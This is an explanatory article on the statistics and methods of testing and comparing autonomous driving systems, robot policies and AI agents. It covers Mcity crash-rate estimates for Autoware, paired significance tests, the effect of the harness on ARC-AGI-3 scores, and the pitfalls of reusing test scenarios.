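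The estimated chance of a crash comes from a model of a human driver, which stands in for the car under test. This works less well for mistakes that people don't make. During the test, Autoware stopped at a green light to give way to a car facing a red one, because its prediction software ignores traffic lights. The model gives no reason to treat that situation as dangerous, so the test does not make it more frequent. A crash caused this way would be as rare in the test as in natural traffic and have a weight of about 1, like the crash with the falling load.

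### Fourteen driving skills

The other half of the Michigan assessment, the Behavioral Competency Test, checks 14 skills separately. For most of them, Liu and colleagues graded each case by how hard the car would have to brake or accelerate to avoid a collision. A cut-in is trivial if the car needs to brake at less than 0.27 metres per second squared. It is low-risk up to 1.96, medium-risk up to 4.41 and high-risk up to 7.06. Beyond that it is infeasible, because 7.06 is about the braking limit on a dry road. A high-risk cut-in requires harder braking than human drivers used in about 99% of recorded cut-ins.

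The team used only the low, medium and high levels. The 14 skills have between 33 and 99 cases each, for a total of 783. The team ran each case three times, making 2,349 runs.

| Situation | Cases | Runs that ended in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 36 | 0 of 108 | Pass |
| Following another car | 40 | 0 of 120 | Pass |
| A car in the next lane drifts over | 36 | 0 of 108 | Pass |
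| An oncoming car drifts over | 51 | 109 of 153 (71%) | Fail |
| Another car turns left across Autoware's path | 99 | 165 of 297 (56%) | Fail |
| Autoware turns left across traffic | 91 | 7 of 273 (2.6%) | Fail |
| Another car turns right in front of Autoware | 72 | 6 of 216 (2.8%) | Fail |
| Autoware turns right | 37 | 36 of 111 (32%) | Fail |
| A pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78 of 99 (79%) | Fail |
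| A pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 0 of 150 | Pass |
| Autoware merges into a roundabout | 40 | 8 of 120 (6.7%) | Fail |
| Another car merges into the roundabout | 74 | 102 of 222 (46%) | Fail |
| A stopped car partly blocks the lane | 84 | 0 of 252 | Pass |
| A traffic light changes | 40 | 0 of 120 | Pass |

Autoware passed 6 of the 14. It also passed six in the May 2025 version, but four of the verdicts were different. For these four, Liu and colleagues had reported that it failed 14 of 46 cut-in cases and failed when a car in the next lane drifted over, but passed all 53 left-turn cases and all 40 cases of merging into a roundabout.

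The team had meanwhile changed how it selects cases, which could explain some of the difference. But the verdict on roundabout merging also changed, even though the number of cases for that skill stayed at 40. A buyer told only that Autoware had passed six skills would not have known about any of the four changes.

### Failing by 7 runs or by 78

A single collision counts as a fail, so collision rates of 2.56% in left turns and 78.79% with pedestrians get the same result. This rule is easy to apply and makes sense for a minimum standard, since a car that sometimes turns left into oncoming traffic needs more work. But the result does not show how much more work is needed, and a system whose pedestrian collisions fell from 78 to 1 would still fail.

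The percentages are more informative, but they are not crash rates for real traffic, because Liu and colleagues do not weight the results of this test by how often each case occurs on the road. The real collision rate could be far below 2.56% if the five left-turn cases that led to collisions are very rare on the road, or higher if they are more common there than in the test.

Similar percentages can also come from different faults. In the seven left-turn collisions, Autoware was already braking when the case began, but too gently. In the six collisions with a car turning right, it did not brake at all, although braking within the limit for a dry road would have prevented them.

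Even the denominator of a failure rate needs checking, because some runs may end before the system meets the hazard. In 153 runs with an oncoming car drifting into its lane, Autoware never steered aside. It avoided a collision in 44 runs, but 24 of those ended while the cars were still 10 to 25 metres apart. Of the 129 runs in which the cars met, 109 (84%) ended in a collision. The published rate of 71% is based on all 153 runs, so it understates how often Autoware failed in this situation.

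The rate for another car turning left may overstate how often Autoware fails. In 63 of the 165 collisions, the other car began to turn when Autoware was about to enter the area where their paths crossed, or had just entered it, so Autoware could not have braked in time. The designers also count a case as fair if a car can escape by accelerating, so these cases may still have been fair, but they are weak evidence that Autoware brakes too late. The other 102 collisions are much stronger evidence, because Autoware continued at 5 metres per second and either began to brake about two seconds after the other car started to turn or never braked.

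### What 36 clean cases rule out

The limit of about 3% from the 108 clean cut-in runs assumes that the runs were independent, but repeats of the same case may not be. In the test with another car turning left, 55 cases ended in a collision all three times and the other 44 never did, so the second and third runs gave no new information about which cases Autoware fails. If cut-ins are equally repeatable, the 108 runs provide only as much evidence as 36 independent runs, and the limit rises to 8%.

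If a system completes a test case three times without crashing, its probability of crashing in that case could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Repeats help show whether a case's result is stable, but three are too few to measure how often an unstable case fails.

The designers' 95% confidence relies on the assumption that a car that passes one case would also pass similar ones. Liu and colleagues set the probability that no failure is hidden near a passed case to 1. The confidence figure therefore depends on how much of the range of gaps and speeds lies close to a tested case, and it could be too high if the car's behaviour changes abruptly. Autoware's behaviour sometimes changes this way. In one case with a car turning right, Autoware braked and avoided a collision when it started 1.21 seconds from impact. In the two repeats, it started 1.14 and 1.15 seconds from impact and hit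 the other car without braking.

The cut-ins were also milder than the designers intended. At least 43 of the 108 runs belonged to the high-risk level, which starts at a required deceleration of 4.41 metres per second squared. But Liu and colleagues calculated that only two of the actual runs required more than 2 metres per second squared. Autoware was already braking at the start of 98 runs, which probably reduced the closing speed before the other car moved over. Slowing down early may well be good driving, but Autoware braked at about 2 metres per second squared in every run, regardless of how much was required, so the clean record is poor evidence that it would brake hard enough if it had to.

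### Three crashes per thousand miles

For the Driving Intelligence Test, Autoware drove laps of the simulated Mcity among randomly varying traffic. Each lap ended when Autoware crashed or completed the route. About 3,500 laps took 936 hours of computing. The weighted crashes gave a rate of 3.01 per 1,000 miles, compared with the human rate of 3.00 per million miles.

This comparison makes Autoware look worse than it should, for two reasons. Official records omit many minor collisions because nobody reports them, while the simulator records every collision, including those at less than 5 miles per hour. The Mcity site also has six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts in a small area, where human drivers would probably crash more often per mile than on an average road.

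Other choices make Autoware look safer. The team gave it the exact positions of other road users instead of making it detect them with cameras and lidar, so the rate leaves out crashes caused by faulty perception. They also excluded laps on which the simulator or the car behaved abnormally, for example when Autoware got stuck, so the rate leaves out any crash that a car stopped in the roundabout might have caused. None of these differences is likely to account for a factor of 1,000, but they would matter if a car's estimated rate were close to the human one.

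Autoware's crash rate was also easy to measure. At 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, a tester would expect 20 crashes in about 6,600 miles of natural traffic, or a few hundred hours of simulated driving. The tester could drive that distance without any adversary and check whether the weighted estimate agrees. For a car as safe as a human driver, the same check would take 6.7 million miles. The result for Autoware is good evidence that its crash rate is very high, but it doesn't show how precise the method would be for a car nearly ready for the road.

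The laps also revealed some of the causes. When Autoware had the right of way, it did not slow for aggressive drivers until they were in its path, which led to several crashes at roundabouts. The competency test found a similar weakness, with collisions in 46% of runs in which another car merged into a roundabout. Because two such different tests found this problem, a developer has good reason to work on it first.

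### Checking the simulated drivers

The estimate depends on the simulated human drivers around the car. To check them, Liu and colleagues compared crashes among them with real records. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan data. The types of crash and the kinds of road where they happened also closely matched Ann Arbor records.

Some of this agreement is a result of tuning. The models of ordinary driving are designed not to produce crashes, so Liu and colleagues added human error. At each time step, a simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while. They then adjusted the probabilities of different kinds of error, by at most a factor of two in each round, until the simulated crashes resembled the real ones. A close match after this tuning shows that the adjustment worked. Crash records from another city,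 or from years not used in the tuning, would be a more independent test.

Even an independent match would not show that the simulated drivers respond realistically to an autonomous car. Autoware often waits several seconds after a pedestrian has left its path, and it sometimes stops at a green light. People rarely drive like this, so records of human crashes contain little information about how a driver following such a car would react.

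In the simulator, an attentive driver behind Autoware will normally stop in time, because the driving model is designed to avoid crashes. A real driver who expects the car in front to move off may already be looking elsewhere and run into it. If this happens often, the simulator underestimates the number of rear-end crashes. It could also overestimate the number, since people who recognise a driverless car may give it more room. Human crash records cannot be used to determine which effect is larger.

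This uncertainty affects the weights as well as the simulated crashes. If people cut in front of a hesitant driverless car more often than in front of each other, the natural probabilities are too low, and so is the estimated crash rate from cut-ins. A better validation would record people driving near autonomous cars and compare how closely they follow, how often they cut in and how they react to an unexpected stop. An authority would need this evidence before using the estimated rate to approve a car.

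Liu and colleagues also had no real data on traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights to compare with their simulation. They say the two main gaps between their simulation and real driving are the realism of human behaviour and the realism of what the car's sensors receive.

### Ten cases and a few laps on the track

The trials on the physical Mcity track were much smaller, and the team intended them only to show that the tests can be run with real cars. A Tesla running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving faced a dummy car turning left across its path and a dummy child crossing away from a crosswalk, both on robotic platforms low enough for the Tesla to drive over. The team fitted the Tesla with a precise positioning receiver so that each dummy could start at the right moment, but sent no information to the car's software.

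The Tesla passed five cases of each kind, with at least one at each risk level. Unlike Autoware, it had to detect the dummies with its own sensors, which makes each pass more realistic. But five cases without a collision would rule out only collision rates above 45%, even if the team had chosen the cases at random.

The Driving Intelligence Test used a real Lincoln MKZ running Autoware. Filling the track with real cars would have been expensive and dangerous, so the other vehicles were simulated. The simulator tracked the Lincoln's position and made them respond to it. In one run, a simulated car ran a red light from the side. The Lincoln, which had a green light, slowed down but still hit it.

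The team drove several laps and saw crashes like those in the simulation, but they report no crash rate from the track. Driving a real car on a real road surface tests the brakes and steering, which the simulation can only approximate. However, the simulated drivers were the same as before, and the Lincoln again received the positions of other vehicles directly. The laps therefore could not test whether its sensors would have detected those vehicles or whether real drivers would have behaved the same way.

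## Comparing one system with another

The Mcity trials cannot show whether Autoware or the Tesla drives better, because the two took different tests and had different information about nearby road users. To rank two systems, testers have to remove such differences before the first run, because no statistical test can correct for them afterwards.

The tester first fixes the version of each system, since one product name can cover several. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, tested two successive checkpoints, or saved versions, of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the newer checkpoint completed a simulated cyberattack that no model had completed before. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), a comparison of models that control robots, also fixes each model's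 settings and runs each model through the whole test three times in simulation. It uses the same three seeds for every model to set the simulator's starting state and the order of the tasks.

Both systems should also face the same situations with the same information, tools, time and computing budget. Two models that perform equally well on a small computing budget may perform very differently on a large one. AISI allowed each model 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) on short cybersecurity tasks and up to 100 million on longer simulated attacks. It found that recent models gained the most from larger budgets.

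The tester then runs both systems the same number of times on every case, choosing at random which goes first. If system A always ran in the morning and system B in the afternoon, the effects of warmer motors or a lower sun could be mistaken for a difference between the systems. People who judge the results should not know which system they are watching, because knowing could bias decisions such as whether a half-folded towel counts as folded. The published results should include the ranking, an uncertainty interval for each score, and the types of failure.

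### Two hundred shared cases

Suppose systems A and B run the same 200 cases. A fails 20 and B fails 12, including 8 that both systems fail.

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 176 | 4 |
| A fails | 12 | 8 |

On 184 cases the two systems had the same result, so these cases do not help to rank them. The other 16 do. If the systems were equally good, each of the 16 would be as likely to go against A as against B, like a coin toss. The chance of 4 or fewer heads in 16 tosses is

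(1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820) / 65,536 = 0.038.

Doubling this, to allow for an equally lopsided result in A's favour, gives a two-sided p of about 0.08, so two equally good systems would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in thirteen. This calculation is the exact version of McNemar's test.

By the usual threshold of 0.05, the tester has not shown that B is better. Of the cases where only one system failed, A failed 75%, but the 95% interval for that share runs from 48% to 93%. The interval includes 50%, the share expected if the systems were equally good. B is probably better on cases like these, and a buyer who has to choose today should choose it if everything else is equal, but a manufacturer could not fairly advertise the result as proof.

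Pairing still helped a great deal. If A and B had faced separate random samples of 200 cases and each failed as many as it did here, Fisher's exact test, which compares two independent groups, would give a p of about 0.20. One system might have drawn more wet junctions by chance. Using the same cases for both removes that source of error, and here it reduces the standard error of the 4-point gap from 2.7 points to 2.0. Separate samples would need about 370 cases per system to match that precision. The gain depends on the systems failing many of the same cases. If their failures were unrelated, they would share about one failure instead of eight, and pairing would barely help.

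A single verdict can still change the conclusion. If B had passed one of the four cases that only B failed, p would fall to 0.035. If A had passed one of the 12 that only A failed, p would rise to 0.12. In a flaky simulator, either could happen on a rerun, so the tester should repeat every case and compare the proportion of failed runs. The repeats should not be counted as new cases.

The p-value also does not reflect how serious the failures were. If A's 12 separate failures were scraped kerbs and B's four were collisions with pedestrians, B would be more dangerous despite having fewer failures.

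### Six runs out of ten

Many published comparisons use far fewer runs. AISI tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network. The network has no defenders, and the model starts with access to it. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often as GPT-5.5, in 6 of 10 runs compared with 3 of 10, but the difference is not statistically significant. Fisher's exact test gives a p of about 0.37, so two equally capable models would differ by at least this much more than a third of the time. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview and from 7% to 65% for GPT-5.5. Given GPT-5.5's 3 successes, Mythos Preview would have needed 9 to bring p below 0.05. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 60% and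 30%, AISI would need about 40 runs of each model.

The result is still useful for AISI's purpose of tracking what such models can do. Six complete attacks prove that the model is capable of one, even though its success rate is uncertain. As further evidence of its strength, the checkpoint completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. On the six longest tasks in AISI's suite of shorter tests, Mythos Preview succeeded every time. GPT-5.5 did so on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit, so those tasks barely distinguished the two models.

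Recording how many steps a system completes gives more information about each run than recording only whether it succeeded. A model that stops at step 31 has got much further than one that stops at step 3, though both have failed. AISI also publishes the average number of steps each model completed at each level of tokens used. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a method for comparing robots on such graded scores and reports that using these scores reduces the number of trials needed.

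### Adding more runs, and more systems

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) explains that an ordinary significance test assumes the tester fixed the number of trials in advance. A tester who gets a p of 0.08 after 200 cases may be tempted to run another 200 and test again, but doing so makes the test invalid, because each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. If two systems are equally good, testing at the 5% level halfway through and again at the end has about an 8% chance of wrongly finding a difference. Five evenly spaced tests raise this to 14%.

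A sequential test solves this by requiring stronger evidence each time the tester checks the results, so that the total risk stays at 5%. The tester can then stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, or continue if it is not. This matters most for robots, because somebody has to reset the objects by hand after every trial.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) note in *AnyRank* that robotics teams usually run only 20 to 30 physical trials per system. With 25 trials each, a robot that succeeds 50% of the time would outscore one that succeeds 60% of the time in about one comparison out of five.

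The risk of finding a false difference grows with the number of systems. Eight systems form 28 pairs, and if all eight were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce 1.4 false differences on average. The simplest correction divides the 5% among the pairs, which leaves less than 0.2% for each and requires many more trials. AnyRank also divides the 5%, but when it settles a pair, it passes that pair's share to the undecided pairs. With three pairs, each starts with 1.7%, and after one decision the other two have 2.5% each. The method also directs new trials to systems that are still hard to separate, and it can use a simulator's predictions to set the initial shares. A wrong prediction wastes trials but does not raise the risk of a false ranking above the tester's limit.

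AnyRank needed up to 50% fewer physical trials than other methods with comparable guarantees. It may finish with a partial ranking, such as one that places A and B above C but leaves the order of A and B unknown. Many robot leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength and sets the chance that A beats B at A's strength divided by the sum of their strengths. The model always produces a complete ranking, even when there is too little evidence to support one.

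### Robots in different laboratories

It is hard to keep conditions the same across physical trials. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) does this with a light box, an enclosure with controlled lighting that other laboratories can build cheaply. The paper tested seven models in more than 800 runs of 90 seconds each and published the result of every scored run. One model, ACT, succeeded in 18% of its 50 trials on familiar tasks, with a 95% interval from 9% to 31%. On a single task, putting bread on a plate, ACT succeeded in two of five trials, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 5% and 85%. Each of the five trials used a different variant of the task, so a failure could reflect a hard variant or bad luck.

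*RoboArena* (2025) compares systems without requiring identical conditions across laboratories. Each evaluator chooses a scene and a task, runs two systems on it without knowing which is which, and records the comparison. Running both systems in the same scene keeps the advantage of pairing, and the final ranking draws on far more varied scenes than one laboratory could build. However, nobody can rerun the test exactly, and the evaluators' choices determine which skills count most.

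*RoboColosseum* (2026) also uses blinded pairs, but under standard procedures and on four kinds of robot, including a humanoid. It compares eight systems, of which five are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements, and three are general AI agents. The rankings on the four robots barely agreed. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.24. Four random rankings would give 0.25 on average, so if the figure covers all four robots, a system's rank on one robot is almost no help in predicting its rank on another.

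All eight systems failed all five tasks on the humanoid. Their success rates would be zero or close to it, but their average progress through the tasks ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%. That difference is a reason to record progress, although a buyer who needs finished tasks would reject all eight systems.

### One model, two scores

For software agents, the harness can matter as much as the system. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, scores a model by comparing the number of actions it takes with the number people take. In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, a step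 known as compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on games that are not public:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

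The best Standard score, 62.7%, and the best Provider Adapter score, 99.9%, came from the same model on the same games, but at different reasoning efforts. When both use maximum effort, the harness accounts for a 36-point difference. With effort set to none, the Provider Adapter still beat the best Standard score by 34 points, and the run cost about $23,000 instead of $26,000.

The press soon compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and that TNW's own launch report had made the same comparison. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. Astra is therefore much better than Sol at these games, but part of the gap in the popular comparison came from the harness.

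### Should both systems use the same harness?

ARC Prize wants every company's model to use the same minimal interface, which gives the model all the information it needs to solve each game and leaves it to decide what to remember. This clearly helps comparison, because a custom harness can supply part of the skill that the test is supposed to measure. In a third harness, where Astra could write and run code, it built maze solvers and programs that predicted patrols' movements. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so they would be a poor comparison for that combination.

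OpenAI had objected to the common harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again at every move. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, and its products allow this. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI concludes that comparisons should use the settings under which customers will use the model.

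OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its objection is sound. An identical harness puts models that depend more on remembering their earlier reasoning at a disadvantage, and ARC Prize's later results with Astra showed how large that disadvantage can be. But if every developer supplies its own harness, a company with fifty engineers to tune it may beat a company with two, even if the second company's model is better. The rules would have to limit the tools, the running cost and any preparation for the particular test.

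The choice of harness depends on what the result is for. An engineer picking a model to build into a product needs a common harness that resembles the product. A customer buying a finished agent needs each agent tested as its developer ships it. A safety tester who wants to know the most a model could do needs the strongest harness available. AISI acknowledges that its simple harness and token limit understate what models can do. Similarly, giving two driving programs the same sensor data compares the programs, but passengers in a driverless car also depend on its sensors.

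ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels the harness. This is the best policy for a general leaderboard, as long as readers compare scores only within the same column.

### Four autopilots and a gap in the traffic

*Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) compares four open-source autopilots: Apollo, Autoware, and the ones supplied with the simulators CARLA and LGSVL. In most of the tests, the car has to cross or join the path of an approaching vehicle and then stop behind another one further ahead. It can wait, or go if the gap is large enough. For example, if the car needs 4 seconds to reach the meeting point and the other vehicle approaches at 15 metres per second, that vehicle must start at least 60 metres from the meeting point for the car to go.

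Li and colleagues calculated the smallest safe distances and set many of their test cases near those distances. Of 14,506 cases, 3,962 (27%) ended in a defect, such as a collision, a software failure or a broken traffic rule. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts.

| Autopilot | Merging | Changing lanes | Crossing at a yield sign | Crossing at traffic lights | All cases pooled | Average of the four |
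|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.8% | 33.3% | 55.4% | 27.9% | 30.5% | 29.3% |
| Autoware | 18.0% | 0% | 38.8% | 16.7% | 22.7% | 18.3% |
| Carla | 9.0% | 17.5% | 47.5% | 0% | 22.6% | 18.5% |
| LGSVL | 31.5% | 10.5% | 58.1% | 100% | 30.0% | 50.0% |

The best autopilot depends on the manoeuvre. Apollo was the best at merging and the worst at changing lanes. The overall ranking depends on how the tester combines the results for each manoeuvre. Pooling all the cases puts LGSVL slightly ahead of Apollo, while averaging the results for the four manoeuvres puts it far behind. LGSVL failed every case at traffic lights, but these made up only 53 of its 4,289 cases and hardly affected its pooled figure. Lane changes made up 58% of Apollo's cases and 17% of Autoware's, so their pooled figures come from different mixtures of tests.

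Autoware's perfect record in lane changes is misleading because it stayed in its lane in all 381 cases, even when it had ample room to change. The successor study, *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025), gave the same behaviour the worst possible result, counting it as a failure to make progress at all four starting speeds.

The autopilots also did not face identical cases. Li and colleagues calculated the critical distances from each autopilot's own braking and acceleration, so one that accelerates gently gets a larger gap. This is a fair test of whether an autopilot makes good use of the car it controls, but it cannot show which autopilot would handle a particular gap better, and it rules out a paired test like the one above. Some of the autopilots assumed unrealistically strong braking or acceleration, which made their critical cases easier to handle. The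 14,506 cases also do not give the precision of a random sample of that size, because the testers spaced them more closely around the points where behaviour changed.

The 2025 study added four autopilots that drive from sensor data using a single neural network or similar learned system. All four sometimes failed an easier case after passing a harder one. This happened in 1.7% to 7.3% of cases for the manoeuvres affected. Of the older four autopilots, only Apollo did this. A comparison that used only the hardest cases would miss these failures and make the learned systems look better than they are.

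The starting point of a run also affected the result. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when the test began at that speed than when it had started braking at 30. Autoware needed 22 metres more. Two laboratories that begin the same approach at different moments could therefore reach different verdicts on the same car.

A mistake in copying a result can change a ranking. The 2025 paper gives Autoware a failure rate of 61.2% at yield signs, which would make it the worst of the original four systems. The 2024 counts show 329 failures in 849 cases, or 38.8%, which makes it the best. The 2025 figure is probably an error, because it matches the share of cases that Autoware passed.

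### When the weights pick the winner

A composite score adds up different kinds of failure, with a weight for each. At yield signs, Apollo had no accidents but broke a traffic rule in 55.4% of its cases. Carla had accidents in 9.2% and broke a rule without an accident in another 38.2%. If a rule violation adds 1 penalty point and an accident adds w points, then per 100 cases Apollo scores 55.4 and Carla scores 38.2 + 9.2w. The scores are equal when w is about 1.9, so Carla does better than Apollo if an accident counts the same as a violation, but worse if it counts double.

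With all four autopilots, the order changes again at higher weights. Lower scores are better.

| Cost of an accident | Apollo | Autoware | Carla | LGSVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 55.4 | 38.8 | 47.5 | 58.1 |
| 5 points | 55.4 | 42.5 | 84.4 | 111.9 |
| 25 points | 55.4 | 61.4 | 269.0 | 380.6 |

Autoware scores higher if the penalty for an accident is below about 19 points, and Apollo scores higher if it is above that. Most people would consider a crash more than 19 times as bad as stopping in the wrong place, so the third row may be the most sensible. But Autoware had only 8 accidents, and going first less often may have helped Apollo avoid them. Apollo crossed safely ahead of the other vehicle in 19% of its cases, compared with 54% for Autoware. Adding a third term for progress to the score could put Autoware back in front.

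Ranking the rules by importance, as ScenicRules does, prevents minor violations from outweighing a collision within one run, but not in an average over many runs. With ScenicRules' example weights, one collision adds 8 to a system's total, while breaking the least important rule in nine runs adds 9.

Testers should therefore choose the weights before they see any results, publish the separate failure rates, and state the range of weights over which each ranking holds. At yield signs, Autoware had fewer accidents and fewer violations than Carla, and Carla had fewer of both than LGSVL, so this ranking holds for any positive weights on accidents and violations.

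## Keeping a test suite useful as systems change

A ranking of driving systems goes out of date when any developer changes its software. Rerunning the same cases may not be enough to update the ranking, because a case that exposed a fault in the old version may reveal nothing about the new one.

*Re-Using Concrete Test Scenarios Generally Is a Bad Idea* (Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller, 2020) gives the example of a car that moves into a gap between two others and ends up too close to one of them. The developer makes the car more cautious and repeats the test. The car now judges the gap too small and stays in its lane, so it passes. It may still come too close to other cars in larger gaps or at other speeds, but the repeated test cannot show this because the car never changes lanes. Autoware's clean record in 381 lane-change cases had the same weakness.

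### Three controllers and nine results

Hauer and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three versions of a lane-change controller. Each version predicts where the surrounding cars will be, plans a path that keeps a set time gap from them, and follows it using the accelerator, brakes and steering. Controller A plans a gap of half a second, which is 11 metres behind a car travelling at 80 km/h. Controller B plans a gap of 1.2 seconds, or 27 metres at that speed. Controller C plans the same gap as B but adjusts its speed more gently, which a developer might prefer for passengers' comfort.

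All three controllers were tested in the same logical scenario, in which the car under test moves into another car's lane. The scenario has five parameters: the speeds of the two cars (80 to 130 km/h each), the other car's starting position and starting time, and when the car under test receives the signal to change lanes. For each controller, a genetic search ran 400 concrete cases, in 20 generations of 20, to find the lane change with the smallest margin over a safe distance derived from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Cases without a lane change received the worst possible score, which steered the search away from them.

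Hauer and colleagues then tested all three controllers on the hardest case found for each. The table gives the smallest margin, in metres, during the lane change. A negative number means the car came closer than the safe distance.

| Case | Controller A | Controller B | Controller C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest found for A | −14.0 | 5.6 | −3.1 |
| Hardest found for B | 2.6 | 2.8 | −3.0 |
| Hardest found for C | 20.2 | 20.5 | −4.2 |

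Controller A came 14 metres too close in its own case but kept margins of 2.6 and 20.2 metres in the other two. A tester who had only those two cases would have passed it. Controller C failed all three, so reused cases would have revealed its fault but understated the violation by more than a metre. Controller B passed all three, but this is evidence of its safety only for this kind of lane change, and the search of 400 cases may have missed a failure.

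The choice of case also changes the ranking. In the case found for A, A is the worst by 11 metres. In the other two, C is the worst and A does almost as well as B. A plans too small a gap, while C plans a larger one but slows down too gradually to keep it. Conditions that expose one fault may not expose the other.

The study covers one manoeuvre in one simulator, CarMaker, and the controllers did not have to sense other cars or decide whether to change lanes. The study proves that reuse can hide a serious fault, but one counterexample cannot show how often this happens. Hauer and colleagues also reused only the hardest case for each controller. A tester who had kept the 50 hardest cases for B and C might have caught A's fault. Hauer and colleagues expect reuse to work even less well between manufacturers, whose designs differ by more than a few settings, which is plausible, but they did not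 test it.

### Do failures transfer between systems?

Later studies suggest that test cases built around one system often make other systems fail too, but at very different rates. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) tested two learned driving planners on the same generated cases, in which the car ahead brakes. On 64 cases built from nuScenes, a collection of recorded city driving, Flow Planner failed 42% and Diffusion Planner 11%. On 82 cases from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenarios, they failed 57% and 28%. Flow Planner failed about twice as many of the CommonRoad cases even though those cases started from Diffusion Planner's planned path. Almost all the CommonRoad failures were collisions with the braking car, so both planners had the same kind of weakness to different degrees.

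In *ScenePilot*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two generators, KING and their own ScenePilot, to create left turns across traffic that were difficult for the autopilot supplied with the CARLA simulator. They then replayed these cases, including 100 from ScenePilot, with six other driving systems.

| Driving system | Crashed in KING's cases | Crashed in ScenePilot's cases |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA Autopilot | 9% | 11% |
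| AIM-BEV | 0% | 15% |
| TransFuser | 4% | 16% |
| TD3 | 20% | 57% |
| BehaviorAgent | 77% | 77% |
| SAC | 60% | 79% |
| PPO | 96% | 88% |

In ScenePilot's set, every other system crashed more often than the autopilot, so the cases clearly transferred. But much of the difference probably reflects how limited some of the systems are. TD3, SAC and PPO receive only four numbers as input, and all these show about other traffic is whether there is a vehicle in front. A system with so little information would crash in many difficult left turns, no matter which system the generator had targeted.

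AIM-BEV never crashed in KING's cases but crashed in 15% of ScenePilot's, although both generators used the same type of manoeuvre and targeted the same autopilot. A tester who reused only KING's cases would have found nothing wrong with it. Both sets separate the weak systems from the strong ones, but the best three differ by only 1 to 5 cases in 100 on ScenePilot's set, which is too little to rank them.

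Two systems can also share a type of fault without failing the same cases. In *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) simulated a car with a blind spot approaching a pedestrian. If one car's blind spot is on the left and another's is on the right, a pedestrian hidden from the first may be visible to the second. A recorded collision with the first car would then be an easy case for the second, but placing a pedestrian in the blind spot would still be a useful way to test it.

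Corso and Kochenderfer therefore reused what the search had learned instead of the cases it had found. Their program combines the results of earlier searches, giving more weight to those that suit the current situation, while also learning from scratch. They tested it on ten versions of a car whose blind spot shrank from 30 degrees to 6, and on nine cars with blind spots in different places. For some versions of the first car, the program matched a fresh search in less than a tenth of the training steps. A simpler method, which kept the previous network and retrained only its last layer, often failed to match the fresh search at all.

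These savings come from a very simple simulation and don't account for the earlier searches. The researchers chose the nine cars because their failures differed, so the experiment doesn't show how often the failures of real systems differ.

### Common scenarios, separate searches

Hauer and colleagues recommend reusing logical scenarios but searching again for the hardest concrete cases for each new system. The three controllers shared a logical scenario and a safe-distance rule, and searching separately for each one exposed the faults in controllers A and C.

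Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt apply the argument to recorded drives in a later German article, *Tests für automatisierte und autonome Fahrsysteme* (2021). A recorded near miss was dangerous partly because of how the recording car was driving, and another car might have avoided the danger by slowing down earlier. They conclude that replaying recorded drives cannot be shown to work better than random testing.

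One objection is that the old test is still useful when the car now stays in its lane, because staying was the right decision. Pretschner and colleagues answer that countless other cases would test this decision equally well, so there is no reason to prefer the old one. This is a good argument against relying on old cases to find new faults. But an old case that once exposed a fault is the easiest way to check that the repair works and that a later update has not undone it.

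Programmers call such repeated checks regression tests. Pretschner and colleagues consider them suitable for functions that the developers have not changed. When a developer retrains a neural network that controls the whole car, it is hard to know which functions have changed, so it makes sense to keep running the old cases after every update. The results should also record whether the intended situation arose, so that the cautious car gets "no lane change" rather than "pass".

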